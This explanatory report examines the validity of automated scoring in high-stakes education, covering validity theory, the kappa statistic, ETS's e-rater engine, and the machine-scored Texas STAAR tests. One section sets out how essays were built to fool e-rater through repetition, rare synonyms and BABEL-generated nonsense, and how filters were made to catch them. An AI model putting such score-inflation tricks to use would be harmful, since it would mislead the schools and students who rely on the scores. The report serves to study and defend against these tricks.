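# The validity of AI scoring in high-stakes education and the case for scoring categories built on theories of learning

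## What a test score is supposed to mean and how machines assign one

Automated scoring is the use of software to score answers that students write or draw themselves. Testing specialists call these answers constructed responses, to distinguish them from answers picked from a list, and call the software an automated scoring engine. According to *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2024), Ellis Page introduced the program Project Essay Grade in 1966 to cut the time teachers spent marking. Engines have since spread to state school tests, university admissions tests and classroom exercises.

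Marking by hand is slow, which explains much of the demand for machine scoring. Zhai (2024), in *AI and Machine Learning for Next Generation Science Assessments*, estimates that scoring one science task takes about a minute per student, so a teacher with four classes of 25 needs 100 minutes for a single question. Public testing is much larger in scale, with more than 670,000 students taking California's school tests on one day in June 2019, according to Bennett, LaMar and Mazzeo (2025) in *Technology-Based Assessment*.

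Developers usually judge a scoring engine by comparing its scores with those of human markers on the same answers. Close agreement is reassuring, but an engine can match the markers on most answers and still base its scores on something other than the skill the test is meant to measure. This is a problem of validity, a concept much older than the software.

### Validity belongs to a use of scores

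Every test has a construct, which is the knowledge or skill its makers want to measure. In a task that Zhai describes for American middle schools, students watch a video of red dye spreading through water at three temperatures, draw models to explain it, and describe their models in writing. The construct is roughly the ability to explain what heat does to a substance in terms of moving particles. Good spelling and a large vocabulary may help a student answer, but neither is part of the construct.

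Validity is how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. This definition comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main professional code for testing in the United States. Its joint publishers are NCME (the National Council on Measurement in Education), AERA (the American Educational Research Association) and APA (the American Psychological Association). In its first chapter, "Validity", the *Standards* calls it incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" (AERA, APA and NCME, 2014), because one test can have several uses. A maths test might serve to place students in courses, to support the award of a diploma, or to inform a university's admissions decision. Evidence that a student will benefit from certain teaching, as placement requires, doesn't establish that the student has mastered a curriculum,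 as a diploma requires, or is likely to cope with university work, as admission requires.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the testing organisation ETS, had held the same view two decades earlier. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he argued that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and to the actions people take because of that meaning. He also counted the consequences of testing as evidence. Suppose a state adopts an essay-scoring engine that favours length, and teachers respond by drilling students to pad their paragraphs. On Messick's view, the drilling bears on validity because it stems from a flaw in what the scores measure. Evidence about whether an assessment has its intended effects is often called "consequential validity", although Messick did not want it treated as a separate type of validity.

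Some theorists argue that what a score means and whether anybody should act on it are separate questions, so a definition of validity that covers both is confused. Shepard (2016) defends the joint definition, arguing that designers build a test for a context of use and that research on its adequacy has to address the same context. The joint definition seems more useful for automated scoring, because the same engine, with the same error rate, might be adequate for a practice exercise but inadequate for a graduation test.

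NCME's *Assessment Glossary* defines a high-stakes test as one whose results have important, direct consequences for people, programmes or institutions. Bennett and colleagues add that the decisions involved, which include admission, promotion to the next grade, graduation and professional licensing, are often hard to reverse. In formative use, by contrast, a teacher or student uses a result to decide what to work on next. A wrong score then usually does less harm, since the teacher can change course the following day.

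The 2014 edition of the *Standards* is still in force and is the latest available in AERA, APA and NCME's *Open Access files*. The associations named a committee to revise it in June 2024 (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024), and a session on the revision was scheduled for April 10, 2026 (NCME, *2026 Annual Meeting*, 2026). At the spring 2026 sessions, AERA and NCME were still inviting members to react to the planned changes. The current edition has no separate section on technology-based tests. Bennett and colleagues point out that it holds them to the same requirements as any other test, which is a sound principle but gives little practical guidance. Zahner reports that NCME members who answered a survey about the revision asked for the new edition to address AI, machine learning and automation.

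### How a score can measure too little or too much

One threat to validity is construct underrepresentation, where the score leaves out part of the construct. Suppose an engine gives full marks to any answer about the dye that contains the words "particles" and "faster". A student who writes "the particles go faster because the dye is red" would get full marks. The score leaves out whether the student linked heat to motion, which is most of what the task is meant to measure.

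The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ for reasons outside the construct. For example, two students might both explain that particles in hot water move faster and scatter the dye, one in 20 words and the other in 90, mostly by repeating the point. An engine could give the longer answer the higher score. ETS researchers showed that long, repetitive essays could distort the scores of an early version of e-rater, the organisation's essay engine.

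Messick distinguishes two kinds of irrelevant variance. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when a science question requires so much reading that weak readers get it wrong even though they know the science. Irrelevant easiness raises scores, as when a student already knows the passage in a reading test. Both threats can affect the same test at once, as they would if a scoring engine ignored reasoning and rewarded length.

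What counts as irrelevant depends on how the test makers define the construct, a matter Messick calls "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader construct that American maths teachers call mathematical power. Grammar is irrelevant to the dye task but is one of the skills an English essay is meant to test. So an engine's good results on an essay test are weak evidence that it suits a science test, even if both ask for a paragraph of prose.

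Human markers have the same problems. The *Standards* give the example of handwriting, which should not affect how markers judge an essay's content. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which untrained markers graded typed and handwritten answers differently. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* describes a question in which students choose an energy source and defend it with facts from a table. A marker who likes the student's jokes, or shares the student's opinions, may overlook a missing fact. An engine that treats the jokes as off-topic could score that answer more accurately. On a test of literary writing, though, ignoring humour and irony would be a case of underrepresentation.

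### From an answer to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed that testers treat validation as checking an argument. Anyone who acts on a test score makes a series of inferences, usually without noticing, and each needs support. For the dye task, these inferences are as follows.

1. Scoring takes the step from the observed answer to a score. It assumes that the scoring guide is appropriate and that whoever applies it does so accurately and without bias.
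2. Generalisation takes the step from that score to expected performance, meaning the score the student would tend to get on similar questions or on another day.
3. Extrapolation takes the step from expected performance on tests to the skill itself, here the ability to reason with particles in a laboratory or a later course.
4. The decision rests on everything before it. A teacher reteaches the topic, or a school promotes the student.

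Each inference needs its own kind of evidence. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for simulation-based training, lists the selection and training of markers under scoring, the sampling of test content under generalisation, and the realism of the test setting under extrapolation. The number of steps varies between accounts. Crooks, Kane and Cohen describe a chain of eight links, from the administration of the test to its impact. Carol Chapelle and colleagues used six inferences for the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, including one they call explanation, the assumption that a student's performance is due to the construct.

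The machine carries out the scoring step. Burstein and LaFlair argue that if an engine is biased against a group, or if its training did not produce scores that capture the construct, the validity argument fails however good the rest of the evidence is. The *Standards* state more generally that strong support for one part of an argument does not reduce the need for support elsewhere. For example, a high correlation with university grades wouldn't justify a scoring rule that rewards padding.

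A scoring fault can also make a later step look better than it is. If an engine marks down every answer that avoids textbook vocabulary, a student who writes that way will lose points on question after question, and their scores will look consistent. Testers normally read consistency as evidence for generalisation, but here it comes from the engine repeating the same mistake.

### How engines assign scores

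The oldest approach starts with features of the text that designers choose by hand, such as the number of words, the length of sentences or the rate of grammatical errors. A statistical method called regression then finds a weight for each feature, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the scores that human markers gave to a sample of essays. With two features the engine is just an equation:

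score = b₀ + b₁ × (feature 1) + b₂ × (feature 2)

Project Essay Grade relied on the fourth root of the number of words, which rises more slowly as an essay gets longer. It is 3 for an essay of 81 words, 4 for 256 words and 5 for 625 words. Later engines added linguistic features that their designers linked to elements of writing such as vocabulary use and the development of an argument.

A person with access to such an engine can inspect nearly all of it. The features and weights fit in a table, so that person can recompute an essay's score and see which feature raised it. They can also see how the features differ from the construct, since a word count clearly doesn't measure reasoning. But they can't tell from the equation why the markers gave the scores it was fitted to reproduce.

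More recent engines learn from human-scored answers without a hand-made list of features, or with only a loose one. In the usual procedure, as Zhai describes it, experts score a set of student answers, an algorithm learns which patterns in the text go with which scores, and the developers test the result on new answers. The most common test in science assessment is cross-validation. For example, developers might split 1,000 answers into five groups of 200, train the engine on four groups, compare its scores with the human scores on the fifth, and repeat until every group has served once as the test. The average of the five results is the engine's human-machine agreement.

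Developers build many of these engines by taking a language model already trained on large amounts of general text and training it further on scored answers. Zhai reports that one such model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, was on average 9.1% more accurate than another, Google's older BERT, across six science tasks.

The more accurate engines are also harder to interpret. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish, et al., 2024) describes deep learning systems as often working like black boxes, and warns that they can reproduce or amplify biases in their training data. A reviewer can still read the training answers, check the human scores, and collect every misscore, meaning every machine score that differs from the agreed human score. The reviewer can also rewrite an answer and see whether its score changes, but can learn very little from the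 engine's internal numbers. NCME's glossary definition of automated scoring includes the phrase "rules-based approach", and it fits these engines rather badly.

The Center for Assessment explains that trained markers are supposed to match features of an answer to the scoring rules, whereas regression engines and trained models typically use whatever features best approximate the markers' scores. These engines learn the rules only indirectly, through those scores, and they pick up the markers' faults in the same way. Tannenbaum and Katz (2021) note that engines calibrated on human scores are not immune to bias. The Center for Assessment adds that the most accurate engines are trained on one particular question and one sample of students. An engine for one question often does poorly on another without further training, and its scores become less accurate when the distribution of students' scores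 shifts. Each question therefore needs its own research, which few testing budgets allow for.

The newest approach uses no training answers. Instead, a person gives a general-purpose language model the question, the scoring guide (or rubric) and the student's answer, perhaps with a few scored examples, and asks it for a score. Zhai describes an early relative of this method that matched each student's answer against model answers. With no training data, it reached a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of between 0.30 and 0.57. A few scored examples raised the bottom of that range to 0.38. Those results date from 2023, and the models used are now several generations old.

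Here anyone who knows English can read the instructions. A teacher can see the exact wording of the rubric, change one sentence and score the same answers again. The model can also write a reason for each score, which is useful for finding mistakes. But the model generates that reason as text, in the same way as the score, and it may not reflect what produced the score. The model's internal workings are at least as opaque as those of a smaller trained model. Repeated runs can give different scores for the same answer, so a reviewer has to check for that too. Burstein and LaFlair argue that validation practice has to adapt to the particular failures of generative AI, such as fabricated content.

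### What kappa measures, and what it misses

Whatever the scoring method, developers mostly report how closely machine scores match human ones. In 2013, Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner published the first large independent comparison of essay-scoring engines, which tested nine of them on eight sets of American school essays. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers on which human and machine give the same score. However, some matches would occur by chance, and a miss by one point counts the same as a miss by three.

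Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for both. In an invented set of 100 answers to the dye question, each answer earns one point for the idea that water is made of moving particles and one for the idea that heat makes them move faster, so scores run from 0 to 2.

| | Machine 0 | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Human 1 | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 |
| Human 2 | 2 | 6 | 22 | 30 |
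| Total | 40 | 38 | 22 | 100 |

The formula is

κ = 1 − (sum of w × O) ÷ (sum of w × E)

where the sums run over all nine cells. O is the number of answers observed in a cell. E is the number that chance alone would put there, given the totals: the row total times the column total, divided by 100. The weight w is the squared difference between the human score and the machine score, so it is 0 for a match, 1 for a miss by one point and 4 for a miss by two. (Many textbooks divide every weight by the largest possible one, which leaves κ unchanged.)

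In the table, 14 answers are off by one point and 2 are off by two, so the observed sum is 14 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 22. The last two contribute 8, as much as the eight answers that dropped from 1 to 0. For the chance sum, the cell for human 2 and machine 0 has E = 30 × 40 ÷ 100 = 12, which is multiplied by a weight of 4 to give 48. The other five cells off the diagonal add 11.4, 26.4, 16, 8.8 and 11.4, for a total of 122. So κ = 1 − 22 ÷ 122, or about 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human and machine scores match exactly on 84% of the answers.

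Kappa depends on the spread of scores as well as on the errors. In another set of 100 answers with the same 16 mistakes, the markers might give 10 zeros, 80 ones and 10 twos. The percentage of matches is still 84% and the observed sum is still 22, but the chance sum falls to 42 because most scores are in the middle, and κ drops to about 0.48. Ranking engines by kappas from different questions or different students is therefore risky.

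A deeper limitation is which students get the wrong scores. Suppose that 70 of the original 100 answers contain at least one correct idea. Of these, 45 use ordinary classroom wording and 25 express correct ideas in an unusual way, for instance "the water bits get jumpier when it's hot and knock the colour about". Of those 25, 10 deserve a score of 1 and 15 deserve a 2.

Two engines could both produce the table above. Engine A makes its mistakes at random among answers with the same human score, while Engine B makes all 16 of its mistakes on answers that express correct ideas in unusual wording.

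| | Ordinary wording (45 answers) | Unusual wording (25 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine A: misscores | about 10 | about 6 |
| Engine A: points lost per answer | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Engine B: misscores | 0 | 16 |
| Engine B: points lost per answer | 0 | 0.72 |

Both engines have a κ of 0.82, because κ is calculated only from the table of scores, but they affect students very differently. Suppose the test has ten such questions, worth 20 points in all, and each student writes in much the same way throughout. Under engine A, students in both groups lose between two and three points on average, and the examiners could allow for that by lowering the pass mark slightly. Under engine B, students with unusual wording lose about seven points and students with ordinary wording lose none, so changing the pass mark would not correct the difference between them.

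In Messick's terms, engine B shows construct-irrelevant difficulty. Messick describes irrelevant variance as "excess reliable variance", and engine B's errors are reliable in the sense that they affect the same students from question to question. Engine A's errors are mostly noise, which tends to even out between students over a long test. If most of the students affected by engine B are still learning English, for example, a difference in language will look like a difference in science knowledge.

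### Rubrics, learning progressions and the design of tasks

To tell engine A from engine B, someone has to find what the misscored answers have in common. How hard that is depends partly on the rubric. A holistic rubric gives the whole answer one score, based on an overall judgement. An analytic rubric judges separately whether each of several ideas is present, and each idea is a scoring category. For the dye task, the categories could be the two ideas that earn the two points.

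A reviewer who sees only a holistic score of 1 where the markers gave a 2 has to guess why. Separate categories let the reviewer see that the engine missed "heat makes the particles move faster", pull out all the answers where it did so, and notice the word "jumpier". A traceable error is a misscore that a person can locate in a particular category, rubric rule or question. Adding up the categories before anyone looks at them, as in the table of 100 answers, loses the information about which category was misscored.

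An analytic rubric can still contain the wrong ideas, or ideas chosen without a clear basis. A learning progression offers a principled way to choose them. It describes a series of levels, tested or still hypothetical, through which understanding of a topic grows more sophisticated. In the dye task, a student might at first think that dye simply spreads, later picture moving particles, and later still connect the particles' speed to temperature. Scoring categories based on these levels would show what a student has yet to grasp as well as how many points the answer earned.

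Evidence-centred design applies the same discipline to the whole task. Designers first state the claim they want to make about a student, then the evidence that would support it, and then write a task to elicit that evidence. For the dye task, the claim might be that a student can explain the effects of heat with a particle model, and the evidence would be an answer that links temperature to motion and motion to spreading. The video shows water at three temperatures so that students can compare them. Zhai describes science tasks that Christopher Harris and colleagues developed along these lines, each with an analytic rubric and two or three performance levels, depending on the complexity of what was being judged.

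## The e-rater essay engine and the essays written to fool it

ETS has used an engine called e-rater to score essays since 1999. It is one of the better documented engines because ETS has published studies of its features and failures. Critics could also test it themselves by paying ETS's practice website for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, to score essays.

### From an essay to a score

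Like Project Essay Grade, e-rater uses linear regression to turn features of an essay into a predicted score. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) presented a version with a small set of features and a single scoring model for all the questions in a test. According to *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), ETS's own compendium of studies, one model can serve many topics because e-rater emphasises form over content.

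*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) lists the features of the 2014 and 2016 versions of e-rater. The account below of development, organisation and vocabulary comes from *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) by Les Perelman, who ran writing programmes at MIT and is the engine's best-known critic.

| What the feature stands for | What the software measures |
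|---|---|
| Grammar, usage and mechanics | Errors that it can detect |
| Organisation and development | The number of discourse units (roughly, paragraphs) and their average length |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are, and how many letters they have on average |
| Grammaticality (2016 version) | How usual the sequences of words are, judged by a language model |
| Coherence (2016 version) | Transition words and chains of related words |

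Other features cover sentence variety, correct use of prepositions and common word pairings, and use of source texts in tasks that supply them.

None of these features measures whether a statement is true or a conclusion follows. An essay that puts the French Revolution in 1689 has the same paragraphs, grammar and vocabulary as one that puts it in 1789. *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing* (Aull, 2024) quotes several ETS researchers acknowledging that scoring systems don't explicitly evaluate reasoning, the strength of evidence or accuracy.

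How much this matters depends on the test. The TOEFL tests English, so grammar and vocabulary are a large part of what it is meant to measure. Until September 2023, the GRE had an essay task that asked candidates to judge whether a short argument was sound. Grammar and vocabulary were only indirect signs of that skill, and they worked as signs because people who write fluently under time pressure also tend to reason well. An essay that is fluent but badly reasoned will therefore tend to score too high.

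### Essays written to fool the engine

ETS ran the first of these tests itself. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) asked experts in writing and language technology to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved, and compared its scores with those of human markers. Wendler and Bridgeman report that the experts got scores that were too high in 26 of 30 attempts and too low in 10 of 24. Repeating the same paragraphs several times worked especially well, and ETS later added a check that sends such essays straight to human markers.

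A subtler trick, replacing words with longer, rarer synonyms, was less effective. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 ETS experiment in which software did this to up to 5% of the words in GRE essays. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score.

In the same year, Perelman and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. Given one to three keywords, it produces about 500 words of nonsense with plausible sentence structure and many long, rare words. An essay it generated from the keywords "snow" and "holidays" included the sentence "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

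Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to the GRE practice website, 19 for each of the two essay types. E-rater accepted up to 1,000 words, so he made longer essays by generating two texts from the same keywords and interleaving their paragraphs. All 38 scored at least 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, and 16 got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long.

Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, repeated the test on a much larger scale. They took 100 questions from five writing tasks in three high-stakes tests and generated at least 1,000 BABEL essays for each question, more than 100,000 in all. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. The 2016 version lowered many scores to 3 in three of the tasks. Scores didn't change at all in a task where candidates compare two sources, and by Perelman's reading nearly all of them were 5s.

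Cahill and colleagues base their explanation on how a linear model behaves. The vocabulary scores of BABEL essays were so extreme that they did not overlap with those of real essays in any of the five tasks, but the model only adds up feature values and has no check for implausible ones. If each standard deviation of vocabulary above average adds 0.3 points, a nonsense essay five standard deviations above average gains 1.5 points, even though the human-scored essays ETS used to fit the model included none like it.

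### ETS's filters and how well they work

E-rater has filters, which ETS calls advisories, that flag essays as off-topic, too repetitive or otherwise unsuitable for machine scoring. In high-stakes tests, ETS typically sends flagged essays to a human marker. The existing advisories flagged none of the BABEL essays, so Cahill and colleagues built a new advisory.

The researchers trained a classifier on BABEL essays and on real essays with similar e-rater scores, using the same features that e-rater uses for scoring. It made no mistakes in telling the two kinds apart on 41,260 essays held back from training. The features therefore contained enough information to identify the nonsense essays, but the scoring model was not using it. The researchers then ran the classifier on 434,656 essays from real tests. It flagged 90, according to the sum of their counts by task (the abstract gives 76, which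 is the count for one task). Human markers had given 89 of the 90 a score of 1 or lower or judged them impossible to score. ETS received a patent for the method in December 2023.

The filter performs very well on a narrow problem. Perelman called it "a solution in search of a problem", since nobody can run BABEL in an exam hall. He worries about candidates who memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and he expects the filter to miss them. Cahill and colleagues concede that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to catch, but they doubt that such essays would fool e-rater as effectively, and cite the synonym experiment. Perelman replies that 5% is only 10 words in a 200-word essay. The synonym experiment changed very little of each essay and the BABEL essays made no sense at all, so neither settles how e-rater would handle a well-coached candidate's essay, which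 would fall somewhere in between.

Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general test. They represented each word as a list of numbers, so that words with related meanings have similar lists, and averaged the similarity of all pairs of content words in an essay. On an opinion task in an English test, BABEL essays averaged 0.093 and real essays 0.132, with almost no overlap. On the task of comparing two sources, the averages were 0.093 and 0.103, and the two groups overlapped considerably. A cut-off strict enough to catch the BABEL essays there would also have caught many real ones. This was also the task on which the newer e-rater had not lowered its scores for nonsense.

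A human marker is much better protection. Wendler and Bridgeman describe the GRE's "check score" rule, in use by 2014, under which e-rater's score served only as a check on a human one. If the two were close, the human score stood. If not, a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the human scores. A BABEL essay with a 5 from e-rater and a 1 from the first marker would have gone to a second marker, and e-rater's 5 would not have counted. The practice website had no such protection, which is one reason Perelman's results don't show what would have happened in a real exam.

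### When humans and e-rater disagree about a group

Smaller errors that favour or penalise a whole group of test takers are harder for a marker to catch. ETS compared human and e-rater scores on the GRE by gender, ethnicity and country, and for most groups the averages were almost identical. The main exception was mainland China, whose test takers scored on average more than half a point higher from e-rater than from human markers on one GRE essay task, a gap of 0.60 standard deviations. Perelman also cites ETS studies in which e-rater gave African American test takers, particularly men, lower scores than human markers.

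Perelman suggests that e-rater overscores Mandarin speakers partly because it misses many errors with "a" and "the". Studies of its classroom version, Criterion, found that it caught only about 40% of them. But Wendler and Bridgeman report that ETS found no such overscoring for Taiwan, where people also speak Mandarin, so missed grammar errors are unlikely to be the main cause. The ETS researchers who measured the overscoring suggested that it comes from coaching schools in mainland China, which teach students to memorise long passages that are grammatical and well organised but slightly off topic. A human marker who recognises such a passage marks it down, while e-rater gives it a high score. This explanation fits the contrast with Taiwan better if such coaching is less common there, but the evidence is circumstantial.

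Later ETS research traced part of the gap between human and e-rater scores to the engine, finding that it is too lenient on language errors, tends to overvalue long essays and occasionally undervalues content. Human markers also contribute to the gap. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found that markers seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, a marker might give no more than a 3 to any essay that ignores the question, however well written it is. A weighted sum can't reproduce that rule, so human and e-rater scores will differ for any group whose essays trigger the rule more often.

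Markers can also be wrong. Aull cites research in which typical markers undervalued answers in non-standard English even when the content was equivalent to that of answers in standard English. If an engine learns that bias in training, its scores will closely match the human scores, and comparing the two won't reveal the bias.

*Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning* (Johnson, 2025), a statement of ETS's principles, allows for group differences in machine scores that are explained by differences in what the test is meant to measure. Such differences don't by themselves explain a gap between a group's human and machine scores for the same essays, because a group that wrote worse in every respect should get lower scores from both. They can produce a gap only if the group is stronger in some skills than in others and the two kinds of scoring weigh those skills differently. For instance,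 a group with excellent grammar and weak arguments would do better with e-rater than with human raters. Whether that is an error depends on what the test claims to measure, and for a test of analytical writing it probably is.

Evidence from outside the test can help show who is right. In an ETS study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students, scores from one human plus e-rater correlated with other indicators of writing skill, such as course writing samples, almost as well as scores from two humans. That is reassuring on average but provides little evidence about any one group. Perelman cites a smaller study in which Criterion predicted course grades accurately for every group except African Americans.

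Newer engines can reverse the direction of a scoring gap. The Hechinger Report describes an ETS test in which GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, scored 13,121 student essays an average of about 0.9 points lower than human markers did. The gap was about 1.1 points for Asian American students. They are a different population from GRE candidates in mainland China, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a fairness check on one engine can't be applied to another.

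### Estimating irrelevant variance in both kinds of score

Comparing averages treats human scores as the reference. An alternative is to treat the machine as one more marker, with faults of its own, and estimate everybody's faults together. Zhai, Haudek and colleagues did this in *Evaluation of Construct-Irrelevant Variance Yielded by Machine and Human Scoring* (2020). They gave 187 science teachers two tasks on their knowledge of how to teach science, each with three classroom videos to write about. Three experts scored the answers. The researchers trained a scoring model on the experts' agreed scores and then entered it as a fourth marker in a many-facet Rasch model, which in a simple form is

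ln(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = ability − video difficulty − marker severity − step difficulty

Here Pₖ is the probability that an answer gets score k, and the step difficulty is how hard it is to move up from k − 1 to k. Only the ability term is part of the construct. A teacher shouldn't get a lower score because a video was awkward or a marker was strict. Interactions between markers and videos show whether a marker is stricter on some videos than on others.

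The machine was the strictest of the four markers on both tasks, but its strictness varied less from video to video than the humans' did. Constant strictness is easier to correct for once testers know its size. Testers could add a similar interaction between markers and groups of test takers to measure gaps like the one for mainland China. But the method measures each marker's strictness relative to the others, so a bias that all four share would look like low ability among the test takers.

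### How ETS scores writing in 2025 and 2026

Most of the e-rater studies describe engines and scoring rules that ETS has since changed, such as the check score rule. ETS's researchers had recommended that rule because averaging human and e-rater scores could introduce "serious bias" for test takers from China. Yet by March 2020, according to Perelman, ETS stated on its website that the final GRE score was the average of the two whenever they closely agreed. Averaging keeps half of any e-rater error too small to count as a disagreement, so a half-point advantage would become a quarter of a point. ETS's current public guide, *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*, confirms that essays still get an e-rater score but does not explain how ETS combines it with human scores.

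The TOEFL has moved further towards machine scoring. ETS previously described a process in which an AI and a human both evaluated every response. Since the test changed in January 2026, candidates write an email and a contribution to an online class discussion. According to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements* (2026), its AI engine scores these responses, and ETS uses human ratings to train and oversee the engine. In *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual*, Manna (2025) adds that people score responses that the engine scores with low confidence and recheck a random sample. Manna also writes that more than one rater scores each test taker's responses, so it is unclear how many responses a person reads before ETS releases the result.

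The writing engine in Manna works in a similar way to e-rater, though Manna does not use that name. The example features for content quality are the number of sentences, discourse coherence and similarity to the question. On 1,914 responses, the engine's scores correlated at 0.86 with the average of two human ratings, while the two human ratings correlated at 0.85 with each other. Comparing these figures directly favours the engine, because averaging two ratings removes some of their noise. If markers are equally reliable, a third marker's correlation with the average would be 0.85 ÷ √((1 + 0.85) ÷ 2), or about 0.88. So the engine is probably slightly worse than a human marker, though its agreement with the human ratings is still close.

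ETS has also considered replacing e-rater with language models. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, argue that such models need more extensive validity evidence than feature-based engines, because nobody can trace how they reach a score. They used GPT-4, now several generations old, to score answers from the GRE, the TOEFL and Praxis, a test for teachers. TOEFL Resources, a blog for test takers, quotes their conclusion that e-rater did better than GPT-4 on all three.

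Language models have made fluent, weakly reasoned essays easy to produce. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, summarises an ETS study in which e-rater scored AI-generated GRE essays higher than human markers did. Hao attributes this to the essays' polished language, which e-rater rewards even when the analysis is thin. Hao denies that e-rater is flawed, since ETS trained it on human essays. That seems too generous, because Perelman exploited the same weakness in 2014. A filter for nonsense would not catch these essays, because they make sense. ETS researchers found that they could detect AI-generated essays with high accuracy, but Hao expects detectors to need continual updating. Hao sees the problem mainly in unsupervised assignments, because supervised tests can block access to AI tools.

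### What an attempt to fool an engine can show

One successful attempt to fool e-rater proves that an essay can get a high score without showing the skill the test is supposed to measure. Developers also learned from such attempts, adding a check for repetition after the 2001 study and a filter for nonsense after BABEL. Test-preparation companies can learn from them too.

But they can't show how often ordinary essays get the wrong score. The new filter flagged about 2 in every 10,000 real essays, so text that looks like BABEL's is very rare in exams, but nobody can infer from this how many candidates gain half a point by padding. To find out, testers would need a random sample of real essays, scored by people who haven't seen the machine's scores.

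People who try to fool e-rater also tend to look for scores that are too high. No BABEL essay resembles the work of a student who argues well in an unusual style or a non-standard dialect and gets a low score for it. Researchers had to compare the scores of real test takers to find that e-rater was scoring African Americans lower than human markers did.

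## Machine-scored state writing tests in Texas and Massachusetts

State school tests are better than trick essays as evidence of how often ordinary students get the wrong score, because the tests produce millions of answers and people also mark some of them as a check. Texas has published detailed results from its checks. Massachusetts uses machine scoring more narrowly, but in 2025 it corrected about 1,400 essay scores.

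A 2023 redesign of the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) increased the number of written answers six- or sevenfold, according to The Texas Tribune (2024), and that December the Texas Education Agency began scoring them with an automated engine.

### How Texas scores an answer

Each STAAR reading test includes two short written answers and an essay. For one short answer, worth one point, students rewrite a sentence or two correctly. For the other, worth two, they answer a question about a reading passage. Essays get up to three points for ideas and organisation and up to two for conventions (grammar, spelling and punctuation). The agency adds up the scores of two readers, so an essay can earn ten points. An essay that gets a zero for ideas and organisation automatically gets a zero for conventions.

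The agency's contractor, Cambium Assessment, first trains the engine on answers from trial questions, including about 3,000 that people had scored twice. The engine uses features of writing quality, such as syntax, spelling and sentence variety, and features of meaning. For essays, one model learns from the first reader's scores and another from the second reader's, and the engine combines their predictions. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report, describes a second round of training on answers from the live test, after which the new models rescored everything. The retraining was meant to match how students were writing and how markers were scoring that spring.

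In spring 2024, these rules determined who scored an answer:

1. Some answers got an automatic zero, with no human reader. They included essays of eight words or fewer, essays with at least 80% of their text copied from the passage or instructions, answers mostly in Spanish, and refusals such as "I don't know".
2. About 10% of answers went to human markers at random. The markers did not see the engine's score.
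3. Expert markers scored answers that looked unusual, for instance because they contained many words missing from the training answers or because the engine's two models disagreed by more than a point.
4. Human markers also scored the answers on which the engine had least confidence, roughly the bottom tenth. Confidence here is a statistical prediction of whether the engine's score will match a human's.

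When a person scored an answer, that score replaced the engine's. Both the original and the retrained models could send answers to people, so human markers scored 28.2% of the 9.7 million answers. The other 71.8% kept the engine's scores, including the automatic zeros.

The confidence rule seems to pick out answers that are harder to score. The engine matched the human score on 87% of randomly chosen short answers but only 72% of low-confidence ones. Two human markers also agreed less often on the low-confidence answers, 79% of the time compared with 85% for the random ones.

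The automatic zeros are more troubling. The Texas Education Agency told the public in *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) that human markers would score answers the engine had flagged as too short, copied or in another language, and it told districts the same in March 2024. Yet in that April's tests, about 10% of essays, or some 320,000, got a zero under the fixed rules without a person reading them. In grade 3 the figure was about 16%. The agency may have changed its rules between the December and April rounds, but a parent relying on its public description would have been misled.

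### What the scores are used for

STAAR results are the main basis for the A–F grades that Texas gives to schools and districts. Five failing grades in a row at one school can lead to a state takeover of its district. Small changes in scores can matter. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the Southwest district near San Antonio rose from 79 to 80, a B, after reviewers gave students credit for typed answers such as "ferst" for "first". The review raised results for about 27,200 students, but it covered answers of a word or phrase, which the engine does not score.

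A human marker rescores longer answers only on request. A parent or school that doubts a score can go to the district's testing staff, who submit the request within a set period. The district pays a fee, which the agency waives if the score changes.

### Why so many essays scored zero

High school students took the first machine-scored round of tests in December 2023. About 70% of those taking English I and around 80% of those taking English II scored zero on the essay, according to the Defender Network, a Houston news outlet. The previous spring, when people scored every essay, one in four scored zero.

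The agency pointed out that many of the December students were retaking a test. This matters a great deal because half of the students retaking the test in spring 2023 also scored zero, when humans marked it. But retakes don't explain the whole increase, and the rest could be due to a harder question, a weaker group of students, the scoring engine, or a combination.

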